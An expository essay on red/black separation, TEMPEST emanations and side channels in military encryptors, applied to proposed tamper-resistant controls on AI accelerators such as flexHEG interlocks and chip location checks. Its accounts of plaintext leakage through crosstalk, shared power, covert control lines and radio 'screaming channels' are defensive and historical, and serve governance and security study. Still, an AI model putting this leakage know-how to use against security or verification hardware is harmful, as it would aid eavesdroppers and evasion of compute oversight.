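# Red/black separation in military link encryptors as a design principle for AI chip controls

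## Link encryptors and proposed controllers for AI chips

A link encryptor is a device on a communication line that encrypts everything leaving a site and decrypts everything arriving. Armed forces and governments use link encryptors to send secret traffic over telephone lines, radio and satellite channels that an enemy may well be monitoring. Engineers design them with red/black separation, which keeps the circuits carrying unencrypted secrets (red) physically and electrically apart from those carrying encrypted text (black), so that secrets can reach the line only after encryption.

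In the past few years, researchers have proposed a device that would sit on the connections of an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations of AI training and use, and check or restrict what the chip's owner does with it. Like a link encryptor, this device would be useless if traffic could bypass it, so the design of encryptors may be useful for chip controls. But an encryptor protects its owner from outsiders, which gives the owner every reason to keep it working, while a chip control may have to withstand tampering by its own owner, who has physical access to it and could, for example, drill into it.

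### One message through an encryptor

Suppose a headquarters wants to send an order to an air base over a leased telephone line. The order starts as plaintext, the message in readable form, and a terminal turns it into a string of bits. An operator at each end has already loaded the same key, a secret string of bits, into the encryptor there. The security of the line depends on nobody else having the key, since an enemy may own an identical device and know exactly how it works.

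From the key, and from a starting value that the two devices share at the beginning of the transmission, each encryptor computes the same long run of bits, the keystream, which looks random to anyone without the key. The sending device then combines plaintext and keystream one bit at a time by the operation "exclusive or" (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If p is a plaintext bit and k the keystream bit at the same position, the bit that goes out on the line is

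c = p ⊕ k.

These bits form the ciphertext. The letter A, for example, is 01000001 in the usual computer code, and the keystream 10110110 turns it into 11110111. An eavesdropper who intercepts these eight bits learns nothing about the letter, because any other letter would have produced the same bits with some other keystream. The device at the air base applies the same keystream to the ciphertext. Because k ⊕ k is always 0, c ⊕ k = p ⊕ k ⊕ k = p, which recovers the A. Traffic normally runs in both directions, so each device enciphers and deciphers at the same time.

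Some ciphers don't use a keystream, and the NSA (the US National Security Agency, which certifies the encryptors that American forces use for classified traffic) keeps many of its own ciphers secret. Keystreams suit communication lines because the device can compute them before the data arrive. Petrie and Aarne (2025) rely on this property in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where they consider enciphering AI chip traffic with AES-GCM, a public method that also lets the receiver detect altered messages. They expect specialized hardware to do the enciphering step with almost no delay.

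NSA-certified link encryptors include the KG-84 family and the KIV-7. The KG-84 family entered service in the 1980s and protected teleprinter and computer data over landlines, microwave links and satellites. A later version, the KG-84C, also served the Navy's long-distance radio. A KG-84 takes on the classification of the key loaded in it. Without a key it is unclassified, but the government still controls who may have one. AlliedSignal designed the much smaller KIV-7 in the mid-1990s to do the same work for personal computers and workstations. It was compatible with the KG-84, so it could replace a KG-84 at one end of a line without any change at the other.

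The TACLANE, which General Dynamics has supplied since around 2000, is a network encryptor. It enciphers packets of data and puts a new, readable address on the outside of each so that ordinary routers can forward them. This is a small concession, since the address has to leave the TACLANE in the clear for the network to function. A pure link encryptor enciphers the addresses along with everything else, so the equipment at the end of each line has to decipher the traffic before sending it further.

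### An accelerator and its connections

An accelerator such as one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has several kinds of data connection. The closest is to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips right beside the processor that hold the numbers making up an AI model and the intermediate results of the calculation. Direct links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, connect it to neighboring accelerators. A host bus, usually PCI Express (PCIe), connects it to an ordinary processor that sends it programs and data. A network interface controller connects the server to the rest of the data center. Traffic is heaviest at the memory and decreases toward the network, so a device inserted into the network connection would have less data to handle than one inserted closer to the memory.

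Petrie and Aarne describe the connections in an NVL72, a rack holding 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Each tray carries two boards, and each board has two accelerators, one ordinary processor, two network controllers and outgoing NVLink connections. The NVLink cables run to switches elsewhere in the rack, so that all 72 accelerators can exchange data quickly. The network controllers lead to a "backend" network that joins many racks together. A separate "frontend" network reaches the internet and stored data, and another network lets staff monitor the physical state of the machines. The rack also has power and cooling connections, which are not usually thought of as carrying data. A single Blackwell chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so anything built around it has to let a large current in and the heat out.

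Large AI models need many of these chips at once. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 of them. A single chip viewed alone may seem to be multiplying matrices like any other accelerator, and only the traffic between chips shows what the whole cluster is doing. This is a strong reason to place a control on the connections. An interposed controller, a device on the accelerator's data path that can observe, encipher or block what passes, could monitor this traffic.

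### Verifying use and limiting it

A chip control can produce evidence of how someone has used a chip, or it can stop the chip from doing certain things. According to Reuters, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, planned a bill in 2025 covering both kinds of control. It would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

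Tracking is an example of the first sort. A server at a known place, a "landmark", sends a challenge to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half the measured time. A reply after ten milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometers. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. This assumes that the key has stayed in the chip. An owner who extracted it could load it into another machine near the landmark and ship the chip anywhere. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that such a system, backed by physical inspections, is the most robust and feasible way to verify location. It also warned that the system has significant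 shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Schemes more ambitious than location checks would verify how much computation went into training a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, and could halt the work if the check failed. In all these schemes, the party that operates the chips and makes claims about their use is the prover, and the party that checks those claims is the verifier. Under domestic regulation, the prover would be an AI company and the verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, each state would be the prover for its own data centers and the verifier for the other side's.

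The prover and the verifier have little reason to trust each other. The prover may cheat. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, and they expect a state to put far more people into cheating, possibly hundreds of specialists. The prover worries that a device monitoring everything that enters and leaves an accelerator could leak the prover's models to a rival, or contain a hidden switch that lets the rival turn the chips off. So the control has to give the verifier convincing evidence of compliance while revealing very little else.

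### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed public attempt at such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which three reports laid out in April 2025. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the reports, and the original concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple. In the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that rival states would like a trusted third party to inspect each other's AI work and report only whether it complies. Petrie and colleagues doubt that major powers could agree on one. The flexHEG device is meant to do the third party's job in hardware, next to the chip.

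Its guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules. Because it is much simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish the whole design and let suspicious parties compare it with randomly chosen samples. The processor could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without revealing the actual number or anything else about the model. The parties could also program it to block work that breaks the rules, or to stop the chip unless the owner installs updates on schedule, say every three months. The proposal deliberately leaves open who may change the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

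All data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne favor it because the guarantee processor can read the traffic there even if the accelerator's internals are not trusted or even understood. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data. Since the guarantee processor controls the key exchange, it could identify which other accelerators can read the data and block unapproved ones from joining. Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller is the most promising component for outsiders to turn into an interlock, because it already sits on the path between servers and often has encryption hardware.

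The secure enclosure is a casing around all of this that shows tampering or responds to it. For verification alone, a casing that stays visibly broken may be enough, because an inspector will eventually see it. Enforcement requires more, since a state that has openly left a treaty will not care what an inspector finds. The casing would then need sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a mechanism that erases the keys and permanently disables the chip before the intruder gets any further. The enclosure is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-state attackers can likely defeat the best ones now available. Sealing the hardware also complicates maintenance, which can be frequent: Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, often by faulty hardware.

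### Where chip controls stand in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, US export rules mainly restrict who may buy a chip, and a bill to require controls on the chips themselves has not become law. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act, as introduced, would make chipmakers include technology to verify the location of their chips before exporting them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* along with its deadline of one year after enactment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach three chip-export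 bills to the annual defense bill, whose text could appear within days; for now, Washington decides case by case whether China may buy the H200, one generation behind Blackwell. The industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March, but Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The same article notes that in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centers. Timing-based location checks have reached the demonstration stage on Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The H100 can also encrypt its host-bus traffic, which protects the user's data but does not restrict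 the user. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use from outside the accelerator, so it is not an interlock. They estimated in 2025 that an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, with deployment in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

An interlock that encrypts everything leaving the enclosure is, in that respect, a link encryptor. But it belongs to a device that must also read the traffic, assess it, and report the result to someone the owner may regard as an adversary. The designer of a KG-84 could divide the box into a plaintext side and a ciphertext side, connected only by the cipher. It is unclear whether anyone can divide a controller for AI chips in the same way.

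## What red and black mean

The official US definition is in CNSSI 4009, the government's glossary of security terms for sensitive systems, and the online glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces it under *RED/BLACK concept*. The concept is the separation of circuits, components, equipment and systems that handle classified plaintext "in electrical signal form" (red) from those that handle unclassified information in the same form (black). A secret order printed on paper is neither, because it is not an electrical signal. Ciphertext counts as unclassified because designers assume that an enemy is recording it but cannot read it. The idea also applies to sensitive information that the government has not classified, so the weights of a company's AI model could be red too.

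This definition sorts circuits into two groups. *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from NSTISSC, the committee that then set security policy for such systems, gives the rule for connecting them. Every signal conductor leaving a red device must go to another red device or through encryption before it reaches a black one. Signals can also jump between wires that are not joined, so NSTISSC pairs this rule with physical distance, with the aim that the cipher be the only path between the two sides, intended or not.

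The rule restricts flow in only one direction, so public weather reports may enter a red computer. But NSTISSC defines a red line as one that carries a red signal or begins or ends in red equipment. The cable bringing in the reports is therefore red at the computer's end, since the computer could send something back along it. NSTISSC defines a black line the same way, for black signals and black equipment. A plain cable from a red computer to a black modem would be both red and black, which is a sign that a device such as an encryptor is missing between them.

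### How the rule arose

The practice grew out of the discovery that cipher machines leaked plaintext. In 1951 the CIA read plaintext from an American teletypewriter encryptor a quarter of a mile down its line. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history of the problem, the Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, then told signals intelligence stations to control the ground for 200 feet around their cipher rooms, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that the signals would mask each other, or obtain a waiver. None of these options required stations to divide the wiring.

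Later in the 1950s the NSA built machines that worked at much lower voltages and leaked less. But David Boak, an NSA veteran, explained to new staff in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) that designers still had to isolate the circuits that process plaintext from "those which lead to the outside world". He called this red/black separation. His description of black circuits is arguably better than the official definition because it gives the reason to worry about them, which is that an enemy may be at the other end.

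A communications board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the first joint policy on emissions in 1958. Its objective was that the armed forces would not process classified information on equipment that radiated beyond the area a typical installation controlled. The board set that limit at fifty feet. Boak conceded that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but designers needed a number to work against. An NSA document specified what to measure and included curves for comparison; a machine that exceeded the curves was probably detectable beyond fifty feet. Canada and Britain adopted the policy in 1959. The policy had no budget, deadline or order of priority, and none of the points that Boak lists from it dealt with room layout.

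By about 1962 the NSA had recognized that it could not make an installation safe one machine at a time. Two machines that each passed the test might leak once wired together, and the wiring was harder to get right in larger installations. The Defense Communications Agency, which was trying to standardize a system of more than 50,000 military circuits, wrote a multivolume standard that required all red circuits, equipment and areas to be isolated from black ones. In existing buildings this often meant drastic rearrangement. A military handbook replaced the agency's rules in 1972, and its revision, the Department of Defense's *RED/BLACK Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987), was still valid in 2000. The name, the idea and the limit on emissions are all older than these detailed rules.

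### The difference from TEMPEST

TEMPEST is the US and NATO name for the study and control of compromising emanations, which are unintended radiated or conducted signals from which someone can recover protected information. Red/black is a way of dividing a system. The Department of Defense calls the two concepts "separate and distinct," though people often use the terms interchangeably, and warns that a facility with proper red/black separation may still have TEMPEST faults.

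Even if every cable from a secret display leads to other red equipment, the display may still radiate its picture through the wall. Good shielding can make such emanations negligible, but if a technician mistakenly patches a red socket to a black one, plaintext still goes out on the line at full strength. NSTISSC recommends incompatible connectors on red and black patch panels to prevent this mistake.

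Some systems have no red/black division. In 1987 the Department of Defense concluded that the security technology of the day could not divide a network in which every computer shared one cable and could communicate with every other. If such a network handled secrets, all of it had to be red, and the whole cable needed physical protection. Emanations were still a concern. One common way to attach a computer was to pierce the cable's shield, and removing the connection left a hole that could radiate.

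NSTISSC treats red/black installation as one of several countermeasures, alongside shielding and equipment that radiates less, and wants installers to apply only the parts a TEMPEST specialist has chosen. That makes sense for distance, which is meant to keep emanations from coupling into black wires. It makes less sense for routing, because plugging a red cable into a modem would be unsafe even if electronics never radiated anything.

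### Air gaps, data diodes and protected mode

An air gap leaves two systems with no connection between them. It is simpler than red/black separation, but a headquarters that has to send an order to an air base cannot use one.

A data diode is a one-way connection. A typical one has a light source on the sending side and only a light detector on the receiving side, so nothing can travel back. The data that does pass is readable. A link encryptor, by contrast, lets data through in both directions but restricts its form. The two can work together. For example, a diode pointing inward would let the red computer receive the weather reports without giving it a way to reply.

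In protected mode, a processor's hardware checks each memory access so that an ordinary program cannot read the operating system's data. Secret and public data still pass through the same circuits at different times, and those circuits share a power supply. The protection depends on every check being correct. Red/black separation puts the two kinds of data on separate wires, which is more expensive but easier to inspect.

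### Keys

An unencrypted key has to be treated as red. A very literal reading of the official definition might exclude it, since a key conveys no message and so is not plaintext in the ordinary sense. But the NSA considers a leak that would let an enemy reconstruct the daily keys the worst thing that can happen in communications security, because it exposes all the traffic encrypted under those keys, not just one message.

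The same reasoning applies inside the machine. An eavesdropper on the line already has the ciphertext, so a leak of the keystream would let them recover the message. A wire carrying keystream is therefore red, like the wire carrying the message. Any circuit whose state would help someone work out the key, such as one that shows which rotors are moving in an old cipher machine, is also red. The starting value that both devices use is normally black, since a well-designed cipher stays secure when an enemy knows the starting value but not the key.

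A key encrypted under another key is black and can be sent over an ordinary telephone line. It becomes red again when the receiving device decrypts it. The key used to encrypt it is also red wherever it exists in readable form, and encrypting that key requires yet another key that needs the same protection. The chain has to end in a secret that a person delivered to the device or that the device generated for itself.

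Ciphertext is black only while its key stays on the red side. If the key leaks, an enemy can read every recorded message that was encrypted with it, even though nothing on the black side has changed.

### Address headers

Data can be readable and still be black. The header that a TACLANE puts on the outside of each packet is black because it contains the addresses of the encryptors, which the owner has accepted that outsiders can see. The original header, written by the red computer, is red until the TACLANE enciphers it, even if it looks harmless. It shows who on the secret network is talking to whom, and a faulty or malicious computer could put something else in it.

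A field that the encryptor copies from the inner header to the outer one is hard to classify. An example is a priority marking, which routers use to decide which packets to send first. The red computer wrote the marking, and it reaches the black wire without passing through the cipher. It can count as black only if somebody has decided that priorities are not sensitive and something checks that the field contains only a priority. An encryptor needs separate controls for this kind of bypass.

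### Alarms and "ready" lines

Suppose a red terminal signals that it is ready to send by putting a voltage on a wire to a black modem. Boak counts control signals like this one as black, along with ciphertext, power and ordinary telephone lines. Under NSTISSC's definition, however, the wire is red because it begins in red equipment. Encrypting the signal would make it useless, since the modem has to read it.

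Treating the wire as red is safer, because it could carry more than "ready". Its voltage can contain traces of plaintext from neighboring circuits. The terminal could also switch the signal on and off in a pattern, which would make the wire a covert channel, a path not meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to send information. If the modem reads the wire ten times a second, the pattern can carry ten bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in under half a minute. An alarm line has the same problem if the red side can trigger it at will.

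The Department of Defense recommends optical isolators where control lines from a red area have to enter a black one. These turn the electrical signal into light and back again so that no current can cross. The Department also notes that some isolators repeat any signal within their electrical range, even an unwanted one. The remedy is to have a clock open the isolator only at set moments, and the clock must be red if the signal comes from the red side. This suppresses stray signals between the clock's ticks but does not stop a deliberate pattern of one bit per tick. An encryptor's owner can reduce that risk by choosing a trustworthy terminal, but not if the red side belongs to an adversary.

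### Telephones and power cords

An ordinary telephone in a red room is black because its line leads to the outside world, and its users should discuss only unclassified matters on it. Its location still creates a risk. Nearby machines can induce signals on the line, and a telephone left off the hook can pick up conversations and even the sound of a cipher machine. The Department of Defense therefore requires separate telephone cabling and recommends devices that disconnect the telephone when nobody is using it. Treating the telephone as red would not help, because its line could then leave the room only through an encryptor, and nobody could use it for ordinary outside calls.

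The same handbook describes secure voice systems built from commercial telephones, in which a computer setting determines whether each telephone is red or black. Of two identical telephones, one can be red and the other black, and either can switch without anyone touching it. The Department of Defense urged extreme caution with these systems and thorough user training.

A power cord isn't designed to carry messages, which is presumably why Boak counts power as black. But the current that a machine draws can vary with the data it is processing. If a filter on the supply to a group of red machines blocks these variations, the Department of Defense counts the power on the machines' side of the filter as red. If each machine has an adequate filter inside its own case, the power in the room is black. The same cable can therefore be red or black, depending on where the filter is. If the filter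 fails, a cable labeled black would carry red information.

Some conductors have no label because nobody thinks of them as conductors. Optical fiber does not carry electricity, but the cable around it may contain a steel wire for strength, and that wire can pick up a signal and carry it out of the building. NSTISSC advises installers to treat a red fiber cable with such a wire like a metal cable. If the guarded area around a building is small, it also recommends keeping red processors away from anything metallic that leads out, which could include a water pipe. A conductor's color thus depends on what information could get onto it, while its label shows only what it is supposed to carry.

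Even this test is hard to apply inside the encryptor. The Department of Defense has a category for hybrid equipment, which can have both red and black inputs and outputs and must be placed in the red area. Boak writes that the distinction "gets hazy" in the machinery that turns one kind of signal into the other. In a keystream cipher, that machinery is essentially the circuit that combines plaintext with keystream. Both of its inputs are red and its output is black, and on a chip the inputs and output are a tiny fraction of a millimeter apart.

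## How plaintext leaks to the black side

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy relied on one-time tapes for much of their secure teletypewriter traffic. A one-time tape carries a random key as long as the message, and operators use it only once. If they follow the rules, the cipher is mathematically unbreakable. Bell Telephone supplied the mixer, called the 131-B2, that combined the key with the plaintext. In 1943, a researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab spiked each time the mixer stepped, and the spikes turned out to contain the plaintext.

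The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, according to NSA's declassified history, they had produced about 75% of the plaintext, which is often enough to understand a message. The test used real traffic in a city, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory result, though Boak told his students that analysts had rarely worked so fast since. The Signal Corps eventually advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their cipher centers. That zone extends only about 50 feet from its middle, less than the 80 feet from which Bell had read the traffic.

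Bell's engineers got the plaintext without having the key tape or attacking the cipher. It had probably reached them through the air. Plaintext can also cross to the black side through neighboring wires, a shared ground, a shared power supply or the enciphered signal itself.

### Radiation from switching currents

An electric current emits radio waves only when it changes. Navy teletypewriters represented bits by making and breaking a 60-milliampere current. According to Navy Radio's *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security*, each make or break created a small signal that could travel through the air or along signal and power lines.

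These pulses revealed the text because a teletypewriter character consists of five bits, and the relays that handled the bits did not all operate at the same instant. An eavesdropper could therefore see a separate small spike for each bit. By 1955 engineers had modified some machines so that all the relays operated together and produced a single spike per character. But the size of the spike varied with the character, so analysts could still read the text quickly.

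Faster circuits radiate at higher frequencies. A pulse whose edges last a time t has strong components up to about 1/(πt), so a one-nanosecond edge produces strong components up to about 320 MHz. A wire makes a good antenna when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. At 320 MHz that is 23 centimeters, and a cable inside an ordinary computer case can be that long.

The distance at which a machine's emissions can be read varies widely. Boak put the practical limit for a typical teletypewriter or mixer at around 200 feet. The Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that also punched tape, was readable in field tests at up to 3,200 feet, and typically at more than 1,000, even in very noisy electrical surroundings. Five copies of the same machine could radiate at different frequencies and strengths, and a single machine's emissions could change from one day to the next as the humidity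 changed or its contacts wore. Finding no readable emissions from one machine is therefore weak evidence about the others.

An eavesdropper can also use a machine's magnetic field directly, but only from very close by. Each relay in an old mixer contained an electromagnet whose field expanded and collapsed as the relay operated, and a suitable antenna could detect every operation. These fields fade much faster with distance than radio waves do. Boak said that even strong ones disappear within about 30 feet.

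### Coupling between neighboring wires

Two wires that run side by side without touching form a small capacitor. If the voltage on one of them changes, a current flows in the other:

i = C dV/dt,

where C is the capacitance between the wires and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes. Suppose a red wire switches from 0 to 3.3 volts in one nanosecond, and that the capacitance between it and a black wire is 0.1 picofarads, which neighboring traces on a circuit board can easily have. The voltage rises at 3.3 billion volts per second, so the current is

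i = (0.1 × 10⁻¹²) × (3.3 × 10⁹) = 0.33 × 10⁻³ amperes,

or 0.33 milliamperes. If the black wire presents a resistance of 50 ohms, this current produces a pulse of about 16.5 millivolts on it.

A pulse of 16.5 millivolts is 200 times smaller than the red signal and would not disturb the black circuit, so an ordinary functional test would miss it. But it is very large for a sensitive receiver. The random motion of electrons in a 50-ohm resistor at room temperature generates only about 0.03 millivolts of noise over a bandwidth of 1 GHz, and the pulse is more than 500 times larger than this minimum. A real black wire has other noise on it, but the margin is large.

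The pulse appears only while the red voltage is changing. A rising edge gives a positive pulse and a falling edge a negative one, so an eavesdropper can see when the bits change and in which direction, and reconstruct the whole message. The speed of the edge matters more than the voltage. If the same edge took 100 nanoseconds, the pulse would shrink to 0.165 millivolts. When circuits were far slower than today's, Boak complained that pulses at high bit rates have very fast rise times, and that a typical circuit board has no room to move apart all the wires that ought to be isolated.

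Magnetic coupling works similarly, with current in place of voltage. A changing current in one loop of wire induces a voltage v = M di/dt in a neighboring loop, where M is their mutual inductance. If a red current rises by 10 milliamperes in a nanosecond and M is one nanohenry, the black loop receives a pulse of 10 millivolts. While capacitive coupling depends mainly on how close the wires are and how far they run together, magnetic coupling also depends on the area of the loops, and so on the path each current takes back to its source.

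### Shared ground and shared power

Every current returns to its source, and designers often give many circuits a shared return path, the ground. If red and black currents flow through the same conductor, the red current produces a voltage across it equal to the current times the conductor's impedance (its opposition to current, including the effect of inductance when the current changes). The black circuit measures its signals against that ground, so the red voltage is added to them.

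Engineers tend to treat ground as a fixed zero, which is reasonable for slow signals but not for fast ones. A centimeter of thin wire might have a resistance of 10 milliohms, so a steady red current of 10 milliamperes would produce only 0.1 millivolts across it. The same wire has an inductance of roughly 10 nanohenries, so if the 10 milliamperes switch on within a nanosecond, they produce 100 millivolts, a thousand times as much.

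The first military use of a leak like this was in the First World War. To save weight, armies ran a single wire to each field telephone and let the current return through the earth. Ross Anderson recounts in *Side Channels* (2020), a chapter of his security engineering textbook, that soldiers soon heard enemy messages on their own lines. By 1915, amplifiers had extended the listening range through the earth to 100 yards for speech and 300 yards for Morse code. In 1916, earth-return circuits disappeared from the area within 3,000 yards of the front.

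Measures against one kind of leak can create another at the ground connection. A metal cable shield normally works best when grounded at both ends, but NSTISSC warns that this can create a ground loop that itself causes emanations. Grounding a shield through a long, thin wire also causes problems, because at radio frequencies the wire is a poor ground and can be an effective antenna.

A shared power supply leaks information because its impedance is never zero. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage falls slightly for every other circuit on the same supply. The NSA discovered that the voltage on the power lines of its rotor machines fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. An eavesdropper could not read text directly from these fluctuations, but the rotors' movement depended on the key. Ryon Page, an NSA veteran, had thought of the possibility that rotor movement could leak in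 the late 1940s, when he walked past a cipher room and heard the rotors clunking. His colleagues assessed what would happen if an enemy could tell which rotors were stepping. They concluded that it would be bad, but filed the assessments away.

Plaintext can also leak through the power supply inside an encryptor. Gabrielson's *TEMPEST and RED/BLACK Mechanical Design* describes noise from individual circuit cards coupling into the power supply's output lines. If a red card and a black card share that supply, plaintext can leak from one to the other even with no data wire between them. Circuits on one chip can leak to each other through their shared supply in the same way.

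Sound can also carry plaintext to the black side. The NSA placed a small cipher keyboard, the KL-15, a few feet from a telephone on an encrypted internal network at Fort Meade and made a recording from another handset about 25 miles away. Each key had its own recognizable sound. The telephone network's encryption did not protect against this, because the system decrypted the sound of the keys along with everything else for whoever held the other handset.

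### Signals weaker than the noise

The example of the two wires gave a pulse well above the minimum noise. Many leaks are far weaker by the time they reach anyone who might record them, and it would be convenient if a signal became unreadable once it fell below the noise. The Shannon–Hartley formula, named after Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley, shows why this isn't so. It gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with as few errors as one likes:

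C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

C is now the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S and N are the signal and noise power within that bandwidth. The formula assumes that the noise is random and evenly spread over the band. If S is much smaller than N, the capacity is small, but it is zero only if there is no signal.

Suppose a leak has one hundredth the power of the noise and occupies a bandwidth of 10,000 hertz. Its capacity is 10,000 × log₂(1.01), or about 144 bits per second. A teletypewriter printing ten characters a second, with five bits to a character, produces 50 bits per second. The leak therefore has almost three times the capacity needed to carry everything the machine types, although it would look like noise on an oscilloscope.

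For very weak signals, the capacity is about 1.44 × B × S/N. A leak with a ten-thousandth of the noise power, spread over a million hertz, has a capacity of about 144 bits per second. This is a problem for designers because compromising emanations often cover a very wide range of frequencies. Boak reported them from almost zero up to the gigahertz range.

The formula gives an upper limit, and an eavesdropper will usually do worse because reaching capacity requires a code designed for the channel, and leaked plaintext is not encoded that way. A capacity above 50 bits per second therefore does not prove that someone can read the teletypewriter. Repetition often makes up for the missing code. If the same signal occurs n times and the noise is different each time, averaging the recordings improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of n. Keys are especially exposed to this because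 a machine may use the same key all day.

The cathode-ray computer screens in use until the early 2000s redrew the whole picture dozens of times a second by varying the current of an electron beam, and that current radiated a signal much like a television broadcast. In 1985 the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck published an article describing how to reconstruct the picture at a distance with a modified television set. Governments had kept the subject secret, and Anderson credits van Eck with bringing it to public attention. The finding was alarming mainly because van Eck needed little more than a household appliance, whereas Bell's engineers had been specialists investigating their own company's machine.

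Flat screens leak too. In a typical laptop, the cable that carries the video signal through the hinge to the display also radiates it. Anderson reproduces an image that Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, recovered from a Toshiba laptop several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls. Kuhn averaged 12 successive frames, which took 160 milliseconds and improved the signal-to-noise power ratio twelvefold. A document left on the screen for a minute is redrawn thousands of times, so an eavesdropper could average many more frames.

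Other researchers recovered card and PIN data from a cash machine eight meters away. In 2006, a Dutch group opposed to electronic voting eavesdropped from several tens of meters away on the type of voting machine that collected 90% of the country's ballots. An eavesdropper may need only a few bits of information, in this case which party a voter had chosen.

### Plaintext on the enciphered line

An encryptor's black output is supposed to leave the building, and an enemy may already be recording it. If plaintext gets onto that output, it travels with the ciphertext. This gives an eavesdropper an easier route than picking up radiation, which requires getting near the building.

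The voltage on the line can be written as

v(t) = c(t) + εp(t) + noise,

where c(t) is the intended ciphertext signal, p(t) is the plaintext signal, and ε is the small fraction of it that has leaked across. The ciphertext is strong and clear, as it has to be for the receiving machine to work. An eavesdropper can therefore work out exactly what c(t) should have been and subtract it. This leaves the faint plaintext and some noise, with no cipher to break.

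Plaintext can also leak through slight distortions in the ciphertext signal. In a keystream cipher, an output bit of 0 means the plaintext and keystream bits were either both 0 or both 1. The two zeros are logically identical, but in a real circuit one might come out a hundredth of a volt higher than the other, or a nanosecond later, because different components switched to produce it. Anyone who can measure that difference can tell what the plaintext bit was. This can happen even if the cipher is mathematically sound, because its mathematics doesn't cover the exact shape of the pulses.

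Boak told NSA staff about two ways that plaintext might leak through the ciphertext signal, which he called "cipher signal anomalies". Compromising signals might "hitchhike" on a radio transmission and travel as far as the ciphertext did, or they might alter the shape, timing or size of the cipher characters. These anomalies worried him more than ordinary radiation did. A spy trying to pick up radiation outside an embassy has to use small, portable receivers and may be caught, while an enemy who can find plaintext in the ciphertext signal can work at home in a full laboratory with plenty of time. For several years, American listening stations had collected samples of US transmissions with possible anomalies for the NSA to examine. At the time of his lectures, the NSA had no proven case in which an anomaly had exposed operational traffic.

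Around 1960, the British government was exploring membership of the European Economic Community and wanted to know what the French were saying. Scientists working for MI5, the British security service, reportedly noticed a faint plaintext signal in the enciphered traffic from the French embassy in London and built equipment to recover it. *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers* (Kuhn, 2002) describes the leak as high-frequency plaintext crosstalk on the embassy's telex cable. According to Crypto Museum, the operation was called STOCKADE, and MI5 and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could read cipher traffic to and from the embassy from 1960 to 1963.

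The public source for this story is Peter Wright, an MI5 scientist who took part and later published a memoir, *Spycatcher*, against the British government's wishes. Wright is not an ideal witness. Coldspur's *HASP*, which examines his claims about a Soviet agent's radio transmissions, calls his testimony on that subject dubious. Anderson attributes the story to Wright, and the other accounts seem to derive from him as well, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is true.

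The mechanism is much better supported than the details of Wright's account. Boak explained it in classified lectures two decades before *Spycatcher* appeared, and in 1951 the 131-B2 leaked plaintext a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Boak failed to find a case in American traffic, but this does not count against Wright because the French used different machines. The embassy's line could quite plausibly have leaked, but the claim that the British could read it for three years depends largely on Wright's testimony.

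### A radio on the same chip

Boak's hitchhiking signal has since been found in consumer electronics. Many cheap wireless devices use a mixed-signal chip, which puts a digital processor and an analog radio on one piece of silicon. In 2018 Camurati and colleagues showed that the radio on such a chip can broadcast the processor's noise, an effect they called a "screaming channel".

Researchers studied a Bluetooth chip from Nordic Semiconductor while its processor ran AES-128, a standard cipher, in software. Any processor doing this produces electromagnetic noise that depends slightly on the key and the data, and an attacker with a probe very close to the chip can exploit it. In the Nordic chip, the noise also coupled into the radio, which amplified it and transmitted it along with the Bluetooth signal. According to *Attacks on Wireless Coexistence* (2021), this extended the range of the leak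 to as much as 10 meters.

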